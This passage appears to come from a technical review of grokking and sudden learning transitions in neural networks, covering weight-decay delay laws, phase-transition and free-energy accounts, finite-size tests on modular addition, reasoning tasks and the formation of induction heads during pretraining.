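Weight norm still predicts the delay well when weight decay is doing the work. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive the following relation, up to constant factors:

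delay ≈ (1/γ) ln(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²)

Here ‖θ_mem‖ is the weight norm once the network has memorised its data, ‖θ_post‖ is the norm after grokking, and γ is the rate at which training shrinks the weights. The formula has the same form as the one Liu and colleagues used. In 293 runs on modular arithmetic and a related task, the delay varied inversely with both weight decay and learning rate. Predictions of the delay made at the moment of memorisation were off by 35% on average, which is good given that the delay can range over several orders of magnitude.

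Truong and colleagues also prove that no delay can occur unless the memorising solution has the larger norm. The proof assumes weight decay, so it does not conflict with the networks of Kumar and colleagues, which had a delay and a rising norm. But because the law does not cover those networks, it cannot be a general explanation of grokking. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that the correlation between norm and grokking is widely observed but that the causal relationship is still unclear.

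Grokking does not always require learning new features either. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) produced it in linear regression, where the features are fixed by design. They used two training points, added three irrelevant inputs, and chose initial weights that favoured them. Held-out accuracy was well below training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000 and had nearly caught up by epoch 2,000. Without weight decay, the delay did not appear.

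Miller and colleagues needed a very particular set-up, so their result is weak evidence of how often such delays occur. It does show that a delay can occur without circuits or a change in features. Any learner that finds a poor fit quickly and a better one slowly can produce it. Hiding the rule among irrelevant inputs widens this difference in speed. When they added 10 to 40 random bits to the inputs of six small arithmetic tasks, the delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of bits.

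### A first-order transition between trained states

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) takes the physical claim literally. It considers networks trained with added random noise until the statistics of their weights stop changing, which physicists call equilibrium. The probability of each setting of the weights then follows the same kind of formula as the probability of each arrangement of particles in a material.

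In one of their models, a network learns from answers generated by a known rule, which has a linear part and a smaller cubic part. Both parts depend on a single direction w* in the input. The order parameter is the overlap Φ = w · w* between the weights of one hidden unit and that direction. With d inputs, its probability has the form:

p(Φ) ∝ exp(−d S(Φ))

S has one or more minima, and when d is large, almost all the probability is concentrated near the lowest one. Suppose S has a minimum at Φ = 0, where the unit has not learned the rule, and others near Φ = ±1, where it has. A slight change of settings can make the outer minima as low as the central one, and the typical value of Φ then jumps from near 0 to near ±1. This is a first-order transition, like the boiling of water.

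The settings enter through a single combination:

u = n²σ_a² / (σ⁴dN)

Here n is the number of training examples, N is the number of hidden units, σ² is the strength of the noise, and σ_a² sets the size of the output weights. For the rule studied, the threshold is u ≈ 30.2. Below it, all the units scatter around Φ = 0. Just above it, some units align with the rule while the others still scatter around Φ = 0, much as droplets and vapour coexist when steam condenses. With still more data, all the units align.

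Rubin and colleagues checked this on groups of 200 networks with d = 150, N = 700, n = 3,000 and σ_a² = 8/700. When they lowered the noise to about σ² = 0.18, the networks began to learn the cubic part. Putting these values into the formula gives u ≈ 30.2, as predicted. The change became sharper when they enlarged the networks and datasets together, which is the kind of evidence the physical definition requires. A network with fixed features would have needed about 500,000 examples to learn the same cubic part.

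This transition is hard to connect to grokking as Power and colleagues observed it. To make the mathematics tractable, Rubin and colleagues replace sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs. They acknowledge that this removes the difference between training and held-out performance, but report that the gap returns with finite datasets. Their second model, modular addition, uses the whole addition table, so it has no held-out entries. For this model, the theory predicts that the error falls by 30% as the noise decreases through the mixed phase.

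The theory does not include training time. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* describes the jump as happening when regularisation strength or training time increases. In the calculation, however, training has already finished, and the jump occurs between networks trained with different amounts of data or noise, or different numbers of hidden units. The theory is consistent with a network crossing from one state to the other quickly, slowly or never.

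### Free energy and the local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed mainly by Sumio Watanabe, gives a simpler formula for this kind of change. It assigns each type of solution a free energy:

F = nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of examples, L is the solution's average loss on them, λ measures the solution's complexity, and the logarithm is natural. Solutions with lower free energy are more probable given the data. The loss term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows much more slowly. A simple but inaccurate solution can therefore be more probable than a complex, accurate one when the dataset is small, but less probable as the dataset grows.

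Take a simple solution A with L = 0.10 and λ = 5, and a more complex solution B with L = 0.05 and λ = 30:

| Examples n | F of A | F of B | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 257.2 | A |
| 4,170 | 458.7 | 458.6 | about equal |
| 10,000 | 1,046.1 | 776.3 | B |

The two are equal when 0.05n = 25 log n, near n = 4,170. The change is steep because relative probability depends on the exponential of the difference in F. With 100 fewer examples, A is roughly 80 times as probable as B, and with 100 more, B is roughly 80 times as probable as A.

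The complexity λ is not a count of parameters. It reflects how precisely the parameters must be set. Let V(e) be the volume of parameter settings near a solution whose loss is within e of that solution's loss. For small e, leaving aside logarithmic factors, this volume follows:

V(e) ∝ e^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If a network had one parameter w and its loss were w², the values of w with loss within e of the minimum would span a width of 2e^(1/2), so λ would be 1/2. If the loss were w⁴, the width would be 2e^(1/4) and λ would be 1/4. The second minimum counts as simpler because it is flatter, so w can be less precise for the same small loss. Researchers estimate λ by sampling parameters near those of a trained network, and have done so for language models during pretraining.

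In the table, n is the number of training examples, not training time. The formula gives the probability of each solution after all n examples have been taken into account, whereas a training run moves a single network through parameter space in small steps. In a grokking experiment, the training set stays the same size throughout, so if B has the lower free energy at the end of the run, it also had the lower free energy at the start. The formula does not give the number of steps the network will need to reach B.

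In single-pass pretraining, the number of examples seen grows with every step, so the comparison is more natural. It still assumes that the network moves to the most probable solution as that solution changes, and does not get stuck near an earlier one.

The example also differs from grokking because solution A fits the data worse than B. The jump from A to B therefore lowers the loss on training and held-out data together, with no delay between them. In grokking, both the memorised answers and the general circuit fit the training set almost perfectly, so the loss terms nearly cancel and the solution with the lower λ should prevail. If storing more answers raises the complexity of memorisation, this leads to much the same prediction as circuit efficiency, with λ in place of the weight norm.

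### Escape from a metastable state

A theory of this kind can include time by supposing that the network gets stuck. A metastable state is stable against small disturbances even though a better state exists, like that of a ball resting in a shallow hollow partway down a hill. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) propose that a network that is slow to generalise is stuck in such a state until random variation in training pushes it out.

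The variation comes from computing each step on a small batch of examples. Smaller batches and larger steps make training noisier, so the learning rate η divided by the batch size B plays the part of temperature. The average escape time τ then follows the law that chemists use for reactions that have to cross an energy barrier:

ln τ = ln τ₀ + ΔE/T, with T ∝ η/B

ΔE is the effective height of the barrier and τ₀ is a constant. Escape time is extremely sensitive to the training settings. If a network takes 100τ₀ to escape, doubling the batch size raises this to 10,000τ₀.

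Ersoy and Wiesner tested the law on three-layer linear networks with 170 parameters and two features to learn. Starting from random weights, a network learned both features within about 10 epochs. To trap a network, they first trained it with weight decay so strong that it could hold only one feature, then continued training with weaker weight decay. The network stayed in the one-feature state for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the other feature. A network that started with neither feature needed more than 10,000 epochs. When they varied the learning rate over a factor of ten, the escape times fitted the predicted straight line closely (R² = 0.991). They kept the batch size at 64, so they did not test its predicted effect.

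In another run with only 25 training examples, held-out error stayed above training error for about 1,500 epochs and then dropped sharply. The drop resembled grokking, except that training error fell at the same time. In grokking, the network has usually fitted the training set before held-out error drops, but this linear network could not memorise the noisy data.

Ordinary grokking also happens without batch noise. Nanda and colleagues trained on the full training set at every step, so there was no random variation between batches. By this formula, their network should never have escaped, but it grokked. Noise-driven escape may explain some delays, particularly when a network starts from weights trained under other conditions, but it can't be the general cause.

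### A finite-size test on modular addition

Bi and colleagues ran the most direct test of the physical claim on a standard grokking task. They trained transformers on addition modulo a prime p and used p, the order of the group, as the system size. The control parameter was the fraction f of the addition table used for training. Their main sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and 10 fractions from 0.15 to 0.80, with 50 random starting points per combination, for a total of 6,500 runs. A finer sweep covered 11 fractions from 0.36 to 0.46 and six primes up to 397.

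For the order parameter, they passed held-out examples through the trained network and recorded its internal representations. They then measured how the variation among these representations was divided between independent directions, and compared the five largest shares with all the rest:

m = ln(share of the five largest directions / share of all the others)

The measure m is 0 if the five largest directions carry half of the variation, and 2.2 if they carry 90%. A network that has organised the numbers on a few circles should concentrate its variation in a few directions, so m should be large after grokking. For each run, Bi and colleagues averaged m over the last part of training.

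Plotted against f, the order parameter rose gradually for small primes and more steeply for large ones. Steepening alone doesn't establish a transition, so they also looked for a point that all the sizes share. For this they used a version of the Binder cumulant, a standard tool in simulations of magnets:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

The angle brackets mean an average over the 50 runs with the same p and f. U depends on the shape of the distribution of m but not on its scale, because doubling every value of m multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction by 16. If all the runs give the same m, U is 2/3. If m follows a bell curve centered on zero, U is 0. If nine runs in ten give 0 and the tenth gives 1, U is about −2.3.

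In a physical transition, larger systems settle more firmly into one phase on each side of the critical point. At the critical point, the distribution has the same shape at every size, so the curves of U for different sizes should all cross at one value of the control parameter. In a crossover, the curves have no common crossing point.

Bi and colleagues found crossings clustered around f = 0.39 in the main sweep and 0.418 in the finer one, with no significant drift as p grew. Their spread narrowed from 0.057 to 0.019. These figures exclude stray crossings outside the main cluster, and the original estimate for the main sweep was 0.411, so the location is less certain than the narrow spread suggests.

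Their other test concerns how much m varies between runs. Near a transition, this variation should have a peak that keeps growing with the system, while in a crossover the peak should level off. They fitted the peak heights with two formulas, each with two adjustable numbers:

transition: peak ∝ p^a

crossover: peak ∝ 1 − exp(−bp)

They compared the fits with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The transition formula did better by 11.4 in the main sweep and by 16.8 in the finer one. On the usual reading of AIC, these differences correspond to odds of about 300 to 1 and 4,400 to 1 in favour of the transition formula.

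The evidence on the type of transition conflicts. In the main sweep, the lowest value of U was close to zero when extrapolated to infinite p, which points towards a continuous transition. In the finer sweep it was −0.67 ± 0.11, which points towards a first-order one. But a first-order transition should also split the runs near the boundary into two groups, and Bi and colleagues found only one group and leave the question open.

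### How far the result reaches

The odds from the AIC comparison apply only to the two formulas. The crossover formula can never grow faster than in proportion to p. If the true peaks rose slowly, then quickly, and levelled off beyond p = 397, this formula would fit badly even though the change was a crossover. The largest prime is also less than eight times the smallest, which is too narrow a range to estimate reliably how the transition scales.

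Another problem with U is that its value depends on where the order parameter is zero, and here zero just means that five directions carry half of the variation. Counting the top three directions instead gave consistent crossings, but counting the top ten weakened the result.

Training time may also have affected the outcome. Every run stopped after at most 40,000 steps of 512 examples, which allows more than 13,000 passes through 40% of the table for p = 53, but only about 300 passes through 42% of it for p = 397. Generalisation comes latest when data are barely sufficient, so some runs counted as failures near the boundary might have generalised with more training.

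One supporting result fits this suspicion. For p = 113, the boundary of the region where networks grokked moved with the strength of weight decay, but in Varma and colleagues' experiments, weight decay barely affected the critical amount of data. A limit on training time could explain the difference, because weaker weight decay slows generalisation, and a run that stopped before generalising would look like a failure.

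The study covers one family of tasks and one transformer design with a width of 128. The results for subtraction and multiplication also favoured a transition, with boundaries near 0.465 and 0.431, but both tasks are closely related to addition. The result is about how the outcome of training depends on the amount of data, not about the jump within a single run.

### Slow relaxation as an alternative

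Molten glass can solidify without a phase transition. When it cools quickly, its molecules stop moving freely before they can form a crystal, and the solid then adjusts very slowly towards a more stable arrangement. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang and colleagues compare grokking's fast memorisation to the rapid cooling and its late generalisation to the slow adjustment that follows.

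The disagreement with the first-order account is about whether an entropy barrier separates the two solutions. Such a barrier would exist if very few parameter settings had intermediate held-out accuracy, so that a network would rarely get from one solution to the other. According to Ersoy and Wiesner, Zhang and colleagues found no such barrier. If they are right, the delay would come from slow movement through a large space of parameter settings that fit the training data equally well.

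Bi and colleagues think their shared crossings and growing peaks fit a transition better than they fit general slowness. But their measurements come from the end of training, while the glass account concerns what happens during training. Both could be right. The amount of data could sharply determine which solution a network eventually reaches, even if the network moves towards it slowly and without crossing any barrier. Longer runs near the boundary would help to distinguish the two. If the apparent critical fraction kept falling as training continued, slow relaxation would explain part of the sharpness, whereas a stable fraction would strengthen the case for a transition.

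### Claims of "dimensional" criticality

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, looks for a transition in the gradients themselves. The method borrows from a model of earthquakes. A program connects the network's N parameters in an artificial random graph and marks the 10% with the largest gradients as active. Each active parameter passes part of its gradient to its neighbours, which may become active in turn. The total number of these events is the size of the avalanche. Comparing networks of different sizes gives an exponent D:

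largest avalanche ∝ N^D

For a network learning XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, D was 0.90 before accuracy jumped and 1.20 afterward. Wang interprets this increase as a phase transition at D = 1.

XOR has only four possible inputs, and the network trained on all four. With no held-out data, the experiment could not show generalisation to unseen examples or a delay before it. Wang acknowledges this and regards it as an advantage, because it isolates the change in the gradients. But the experiment shows a jump in fitting the training data, which is not grokking.

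Wang's companion study, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026), does use a proper split, training transformers on 80% of the table for addition modulo 59. D fell from 1.12 to 0.92, whereas it rose on XOR, although the XOR paper describes the two signatures as identical. The companion study takes this difference as a sign that both systems are drawn towards a common critical point at D = 1.

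A simpler reading is possible because random gradients with no structure also give D ≈ 1. This is expected, since the method always starts with a tenth of the parameters active, a number proportional to N. A drift across this baseline in either direction shows that the structure of the gradients changed, but not that anything critical happens at the baseline. The differences are also small compared with the effect of the measurement. On modular addition, letting the avalanche procedure alter the training updates changed D by up to 0.14, more than either value's distance from 1.

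Wang suggests using D as an early warning, because runs that grokked and runs that did not had different values 100 to 200 epochs before accuracy rose. But the two groups were not matched by network width, which matters because D is calculated by comparing widths. The runs that grokked came from six chosen widths, and the others came from every available width. The crossing at D = 1 was also clear only when the runs were aligned by the time each one grokked, not when they were compared by ordinary training time, so an observer who did not yet know when a network would grok could not have used it.

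## Experiments on language-like and reasoning tasks with a fixed training set

Most of the evidence so far comes from arithmetic tables, which have one exact rule and a few thousand entries. Several groups have also looked for grokking in tasks closer to language. Most kept the training set fixed and repeated it many times, which makes it easy to measure any delay between fitting the training data and generalizing to new examples.

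### Sentence structure

English forms a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front, so "The dog will bark" becomes "Will the dog bark?" Someone who had seen only simple sentences might conclude that the first auxiliary moves, or that the main clause's auxiliary does. The two rules give different results for "The dog that can swim will bark." Moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Can the dog that swim will bark?", so the correct rule must depend on how words group into clauses.

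In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on 100,000 examples that fit both rules, then tested them on sentences where only the hierarchical rule works. They ran similar tests with 100,000 examples of verb inflection and 200,000 strings of nested brackets. The networks had between 2 and 10 layers, with ten random starting points at each depth, and trained for 300,000 steps, or 400,000 for the brackets.

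Accuracy on new sentences like those in the training set levelled off early. At that point, average accuracy on sentences that require the hierarchical rule was below 40% for questions and below 50% for verbs. With further training, it rose to roughly 90% and 80%. Earlier studies had stopped training at the early plateau and concluded that ordinary transformers fail these tests.

The late improvement required long training and an intermediate depth, and very shallow or very deep networks rarely showed it. Weight norm grew at every depth and did not distinguish the networks that improved from those that did not. A better indicator was how closely a tree-shaped computation could approximate the way the network processed a sentence. This measure was highest at the depth that generalised best.

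Murty and colleagues call the pattern structural grokking, but it differs from grokking on arithmetic tables. The delay they report starts when accuracy levels off on held-out sentences of the kind seen in training, so the network has already learned something general by then. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), a later study of the same problem, also makes this distinction, describing structural grokking as a move from a simple linear rule to the hierarchical one. The improvement was also gradual, so this is better evidence of a delay than of a jump.

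### Two-step reasoning over invented facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, tested whether a transformer can learn to combine facts without writing out the middle step. For example, if Ada's teacher is Ben and Ben was born in Leeds, then Ada's teacher was born in Leeds. They invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random "atomic" facts, 40,000 in total. They trained the network on all the atomic facts and on some of the "inferred" facts that follow from joining two of them.

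Wang and colleagues' easier test used held-out inferred facts whose atomic parts appeared in other training inferences. For the harder test, they kept 5% of the atomic facts out of all training inferences. The network still learned these facts individually, but it had to combine them for the first time in the test. They call this out-of-distribution generalisation.

The network was an 8-layer version of GPT-2, an early language model, and was trained with weight decay. In the main run, the training set contained 7.2 inferred facts for every atomic fact available for inference. Training accuracy passed 99% at about 14,000 steps, and until then accuracy on the easier test had not exceeded 9.2%. Accuracy on this test became almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. At the batch size of 512, fitting the data took about 23 passes through the training set, and generalising took more than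 1,100. On the harder test, the network showed no sign of generalising even after 2 million steps.

The ratio of inferred to atomic facts strongly affected the delay. At a ratio of 18, accuracy on the easier test reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data. When Wang and colleagues fixed the ratio at 9 and varied the number of entities, the gap between the training and test curves hardly changed. They conclude that the distribution of the data, rather than its size, is the critical factor in grokking.

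This result is closer to the earlier ones on dataset size than it seems. Each atomic fact available for inference can be chained to about 19 others, so there are only about 19 possible inferred facts per atomic fact. A ratio of 7.2 therefore covers about 38% of the possible inferences, and a ratio of 18 covers about 95%. Raising the ratio is much like training on a larger share of an arithmetic table, which Power and colleagues had already found to shorten the delay. Adding entities is different because it adds facts that any solution must store.

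Wang and colleagues explain the effect of the ratio through circuit efficiency. Suppose there are A atomic facts and φ inferred facts for each of them. Counting only the facts that each circuit has to store gives:

memorising circuit: (1 + φ)A

general circuit: at most 2A

At a ratio of 7.2, the memorising circuit stores at least 4.1 times as many facts as the generalising circuit. Adding entities changes A but not this comparison, which is why it has little effect. As the explanation predicts, stronger weight decay made the network generalise sooner.

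### Why comparison transfers and composition does not

To locate the general circuit, Wang and colleagues ran the network on a question and on an altered version with a different answer. They copied one internal state from the altered run into the normal run and checked whether the prediction changed. They also applied the network's output layer to internal states to see which words it would produce.

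The lower layers look up the first fact and produce the linking entity, Ben in the example. The upper layers then look up the second fact, starting from Ben. The linking entity was already present in the network once it had fitted the training data, but at first it had little influence on the answer. Its influence grew during grokking as the upper layers learned the second step. Before that, the network had probably linked each question directly to a memorised answer.

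This circuit needs two copies of many facts, one in the lower layers for the first step and one in the upper layers for the second. Training doesn't reward storing a fact in the upper layers if no training inference uses it as a second step. On the harder test, the network therefore finds the linking entity but can't look up what follows. A transformer variant that shares parameters between layers did better.

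Comparison tasks avoid the problem. Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 entities values for 20 attributes, such as age, and trained the network to answer which of two entities had the higher value. The network again generalised long after fitting its training data, but this time it also passed the harder test. It looks up both values in parallel in the lower layers and compares them in higher layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. A late jump in accuracy can therefore come from a rule that works for every fact the network has learned, or from one that works only for facts it combined during training.

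### Questions from Wikipedia

In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) tried to reproduce these results with 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. They trained an 8-layer GPT-2-style transformer from scratch with strong weight decay for up to about 300,000 steps. On the original data, which have only about one inferred fact for every two atomic facts, the network reached 100% training accuracy on comparison questions but showed no late jump.

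They then used a language model to generate more facts and questions. For comparison, they expanded 120 atomic and 60 inferred facts to 1,000 and 8,000. For composition, they expanded 200 and 100 to 800 and 5,000. With the facts reduced to short triplets such as "Paris, country, France", the best of three runs gave these accuracies:

| Task | New combinations of familiar kinds | Out of distribution |
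|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 100% | 96% |
| Composition | 93% | 7% |

Without the added data, out-of-distribution accuracy was 59% on comparison and 3% on composition. The network learned more slowly from full Wikipedia paragraphs than from triplets, and the gains were modest.

Abramov and colleagues describe this as extending grokking to real-world factual data, but over 99% of the inferred comparison facts came from the augmentation. The questions on which the model succeeded ask whether two places are in the same country, so guessing yes or no would be right about half the time. The training set also had only 9,000 examples, so 300,000 steps at a batch size of 512 is about 17,000 passes through it. The result does support Wang and colleagues' finding that comparison transfers and composition does not.

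### Film reviews and a critical amount of data

Liu and colleagues had already produced a delay on 1,000 film reviews by enlarging the initial weights. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to about 21,000 IMDB film reviews. They trained a one-layer transformer to classify each review as positive or negative. To create the delay, they multiplied the initial weights by 10, used weak weight decay and turned off dropout. They needed extensive trials to find settings that worked.

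The network fitted its training reviews quickly, but its test accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. After about 350,000 steps, test accuracy jumped to about 87%. With a batch size of 128, that many steps is about 2,100 passes through the full training set.

Zhu and colleagues then varied the training set size. With too little data, the network generalised weakly, reaching about 67%. Near a critical size it generalised well but late, and above that size it tended to generalise sooner. The change was smoother than on modular addition. On about 350,000 Yelp reviews, the network fitted the training data and generalised at the same time, and a delay appeared only after they cut the training set to a tenth of its size. A medical question-answering task with 6,500 examples showed a similar pattern, though training was less stable.

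Zhu and colleagues suggest that grokking may be hidden in large language models because learning is too fast for the delay to be seen, and that their settings slow learning enough to reveal it. The experiments do not establish that the delay exists in ordinary training, because the enlarged weights may have created it. The researchers also doubt that their method would slow a large model enough to show the same pattern.

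### Competing circuits as a common cause

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, try to explain grokking and emergent abilities together. They extend the idea that memorising and general circuits compete to networks of different sizes. A larger network can memorise more examples. On addition modulo 113, they found that it also needs fewer examples for the general circuit to outcompete the memorising one. A one-layer transformer of width 64 generalised almost perfectly from 3,000 examples, while one of width 32 needed 4,000.

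These two trends divide the combinations of network size and data into four regimes:

| Regime | Amount of training data | Course of training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | More than the network can memorise | Memorises part, then generalises as training accuracy also rises | Width 8, 3,000 examples |
| Ungrokking | Memorisable, below the critical size | Memorises and never generalises | Width 32, 2,600 examples |
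| Semi-grokking | Close to the critical size | Memorises, then partly generalises | Width 32, 3,000 examples |
| Grokking | Memorisable, above the critical size | Memorises, then generalises almost fully | Width 64, 3,000 examples |

Held-out accuracy rises late in both progression and grokking, but for different reasons. In progression, the network can't memorise all its data, so it can lower the training loss further only by learning the rule, and its weight norm rises. In grokking, the network already fits the training data, and its weight norm falls as it moves to a more efficient circuit.

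The account also covers double descent, in which performance improves, worsens and then improves again as networks grow. With 2,600 examples, held-out accuracy first rose with width, fell to zero between widths 24 and 40, and then recovered. With 4,000 or more examples, the networks skipped pure memorisation and accuracy rose steadily with width.

To connect this to emergent abilities, Huang and colleagues trained networks on 3,000 addition examples mixed with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction examples whose random answers could only be memorised. Held-out accuracy on addition stayed near zero until the network was about 1,570 times larger than one trained on addition alone, and then rose. Huang and colleagues suggest that language models face a similar mixture, because pretraining requires them to store many facts while learning general skills.

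Their explanation is that a small network uses up its capacity on memorising, while a large one has capacity left over. Two details count against this. Doubling the random data barely changed the network size at which addition appeared, although the extra data should have used up more capacity. Song and Ye's estimate of how much a transformer can store also implies that about 80,000 parameters, close to the size of the smallest network in the experiment, would be enough to hold every answer in the largest mixture.

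Interference between the two tasks may matter more than storage. When Huang and colleagues gave each task its own part of the network's feed-forward layer, much smaller networks learned addition. They plotted the best of three runs at each size, so the curve doesn't show how often networks of that size do that well.

Zhu and colleagues found the opposite trend on film reviews, where larger networks needed more data to generalise. The team had multiplied all the initial weights by 10, which may have put larger networks at a disadvantage, but neither study tested this. Without an explanation for the conflict, we can't assume that the map of four regimes for modular addition also applies to language.

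### A jump that depends on connections in the data

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival account in which the structure of the data determines when a jump occurs. In its experiment, a program generates new strings at every step instead of drawing them from a fixed training set, so the transformer rarely sees the same string twice, as in single-pass pretraining.

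The strings come from an artificial language with a grammar and limits on which words go together. For example, "walk" can describe a man but not a telephone. The language has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided among 10 classes. The network learns to produce valid sentences, to unscramble shuffled ones and to build sentences from given words.

The network learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At about 1,000 steps, its accuracy in matching subjects, verbs and objects rose suddenly from near zero to near 100%, and the loss dropped at the same time. Unscrambling improved soon afterwards. Much later, the network began to improve at matching entities with descriptive properties and eventually reached 30–35%. Remembering the pairs it had seen could explain at most about 20%, so it must have started to infer new ones.

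Lubana and colleagues compare this last change to percolation, the sudden appearance of a large connected cluster in a random network. In this network, a line joins each entity to each property that the transformer has seen it with. If "man" and "lawyer" share some properties, the transformer might infer that a lawyer can have the other properties of a man, but it can only make such an inference if a path of lines connects the entity to the property.

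Let E be the number of entities, K the number of properties and p the fraction of possible pairs seen so far. An entity has about pK lines to properties, and each property has about pE lines to entities. Going from an entity to its properties and on to other entities therefore reaches about p²EK of them. A cluster can keep growing only when this number is above 1, which gives the threshold:

p_c = 1/√(EK)

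The number of pairs at the threshold is p_c × EK = √(EK), or about 4,000 of the 16.2 million possible pairs. If the number of pairs seen grows in proportion to training steps, the time until the jump should be proportional to √K when E is fixed, so quadrupling the number of properties should double that time.

The point at which matching descriptive properties began to improve did move in proportion to √K. For unscrambling, the delay was instead proportional to K^1.5, so four times as many properties means a delay eight times as long. Lubana and colleagues do not explain this. The model predicts how the jump moves when K changes, but not the step at which it occurs.

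Percolation on a random network is a phase transition in the physical sense, because the change sharpens as the network grows. The evidence for such a transition in the transformer is weaker, because its performance curves kept a similar shape as the number of properties increased. This fits a common cause but does not show sharpening.

In a 2024 version of the paper, Lubana and colleagues argue that explanations of grokking that depend on the model perfectly memorising its training data are unlikely to apply to their results. They describe the last change as a move from memorising pairs to generalising. This resembles grokking in mechanism, but there is no delay between fitting a training set and generalising from it.

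### From repeated data to pretraining

Differences in repetition are the main obstacle to applying the fixed-dataset results to pretraining, as they were for the arithmetic experiments. The number of passes through the data somewhat understates how much repetition a language model gets, because web text repeats well-known facts in many wordings, and such a fact may appear thousands of times in one pass. Most obscure facts appear only rarely, and seldom in combination with others.

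*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes that language models acquire this kind of silent reasoning through grokking. That goes further than the experiments show, because Wang and colleagues' network learned to combine facts with almost no delay when the ratio was 18, so grokking is not the only route even in their setting. They acknowledge that their set-up is some distance from practice, and *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), which reuses their method of generating data, calls the dataset "highly simplified".

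The finding most likely to carry over concerns which facts a model can combine. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) studied two-step questions about invented people in ordinary language. Their models often failed to combine two facts even when they answered 97% of the single-fact questions correctly. Adding examples of combined facts to pretraining helped with new questions about the people in those examples, but never with questions about people who appeared in none of them. Wang and colleagues found something similar on their harder test, where even 2 million training steps did not help.

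## Abrupt changes observed during language model pretraining

Researchers can look for sudden changes in pretraining by saving checkpoints and measuring each one. The best-documented cases are the appearance of induction heads, grammatical attention patterns and the ability to recall facts. In all three, both the network's internals and its performance change, which makes them good candidates for comparison with grokking.

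### Induction heads

An attention head is a component of a transformer that, at each position in a text, selects earlier positions and copies information from them. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. The natural guess for the next token is C, because C followed B the first time. A transformer can make this prediction with two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head copies information from each token to the position after it. The position that holds C then also records that B came before it.
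2. At the second B, a matching head searches for a position that records B as its predecessor. It finds C and raises the probability that C comes next.

The matching head is the induction head. The procedure works for any tokens, even in sequences the model has never seen, so it is a general rule rather than a stored list of common phrases.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked 34 transformers through training to study in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions without any change to its parameters. They measured this ability by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

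In models with more than one layer, this gain was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It reached roughly 0.4 by about 5 billion tokens and then stayed there, with similar values across many model sizes. A gain of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as much probability late in the text as near the beginning. Induction heads formed in the same window, which covers perhaps 1–2% of a large model's training. The training loss also had a small bump there, where it fell more steeply than just before or after.

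The changes in individual predictions fit this explanation. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became much better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

One-layer models can't pass information from one head to a later one, and they showed no bump and little in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues used this to design an intervention. A head chooses where to attend by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. They replaced each key with a mixture of its own key and the one before it:

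new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j−1)

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. With this "smeared key", the position that holds C also carries information about B, so a single head can perform the task alone. One-layer models with smeared keys acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than they did without them.

This is better evidence than the shared timing, because the researchers changed when the ability appeared by making the circuit easier to build. They also removed induction heads from small trained models, and in those made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They did not run this test on their largest models. They also had only about 15 checkpoints for those models, too few to show the order of events within the window. They note that models might be learning to combine layers in general at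 this stage, which could produce induction heads and other useful circuits at the same time.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work in which some induction heads later turn into heads of another type, which come to dominate learning from examples in a prompt.

### What sets the timing

Models take longer to form an induction head when the relevant token is harder to find. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a minimal in-context learning task with a modified transformer. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter space and found that only three of them account for the appearance of the induction head. The time it takes to appear grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length roughly quadruples the time.

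*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) analyses a related task, in which the answer depends on one relevant token in a long sequence. With sequences of 512 tokens and no repetition, performance plateaus before it improves. The study reports benefits from repeating the relevant token within one input and from repeating particular information across many inputs, both of which are common in ordinary text. Repetition here helps the network learn which token to attend to, whereas in the arithmetic experiments it gave the network time to memorise.

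### Syntax in masked language models

BERT is a masked language model, which learns by predicting words hidden at random in a text. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) followed how BERT models learned grammar as they trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in particular grammatical relations, such as connecting a verb to its object or a noun to its adjective. Chen and colleagues measured this structure by checking how well the attention patterns matched the grammatical links that linguists had marked in newspaper text.

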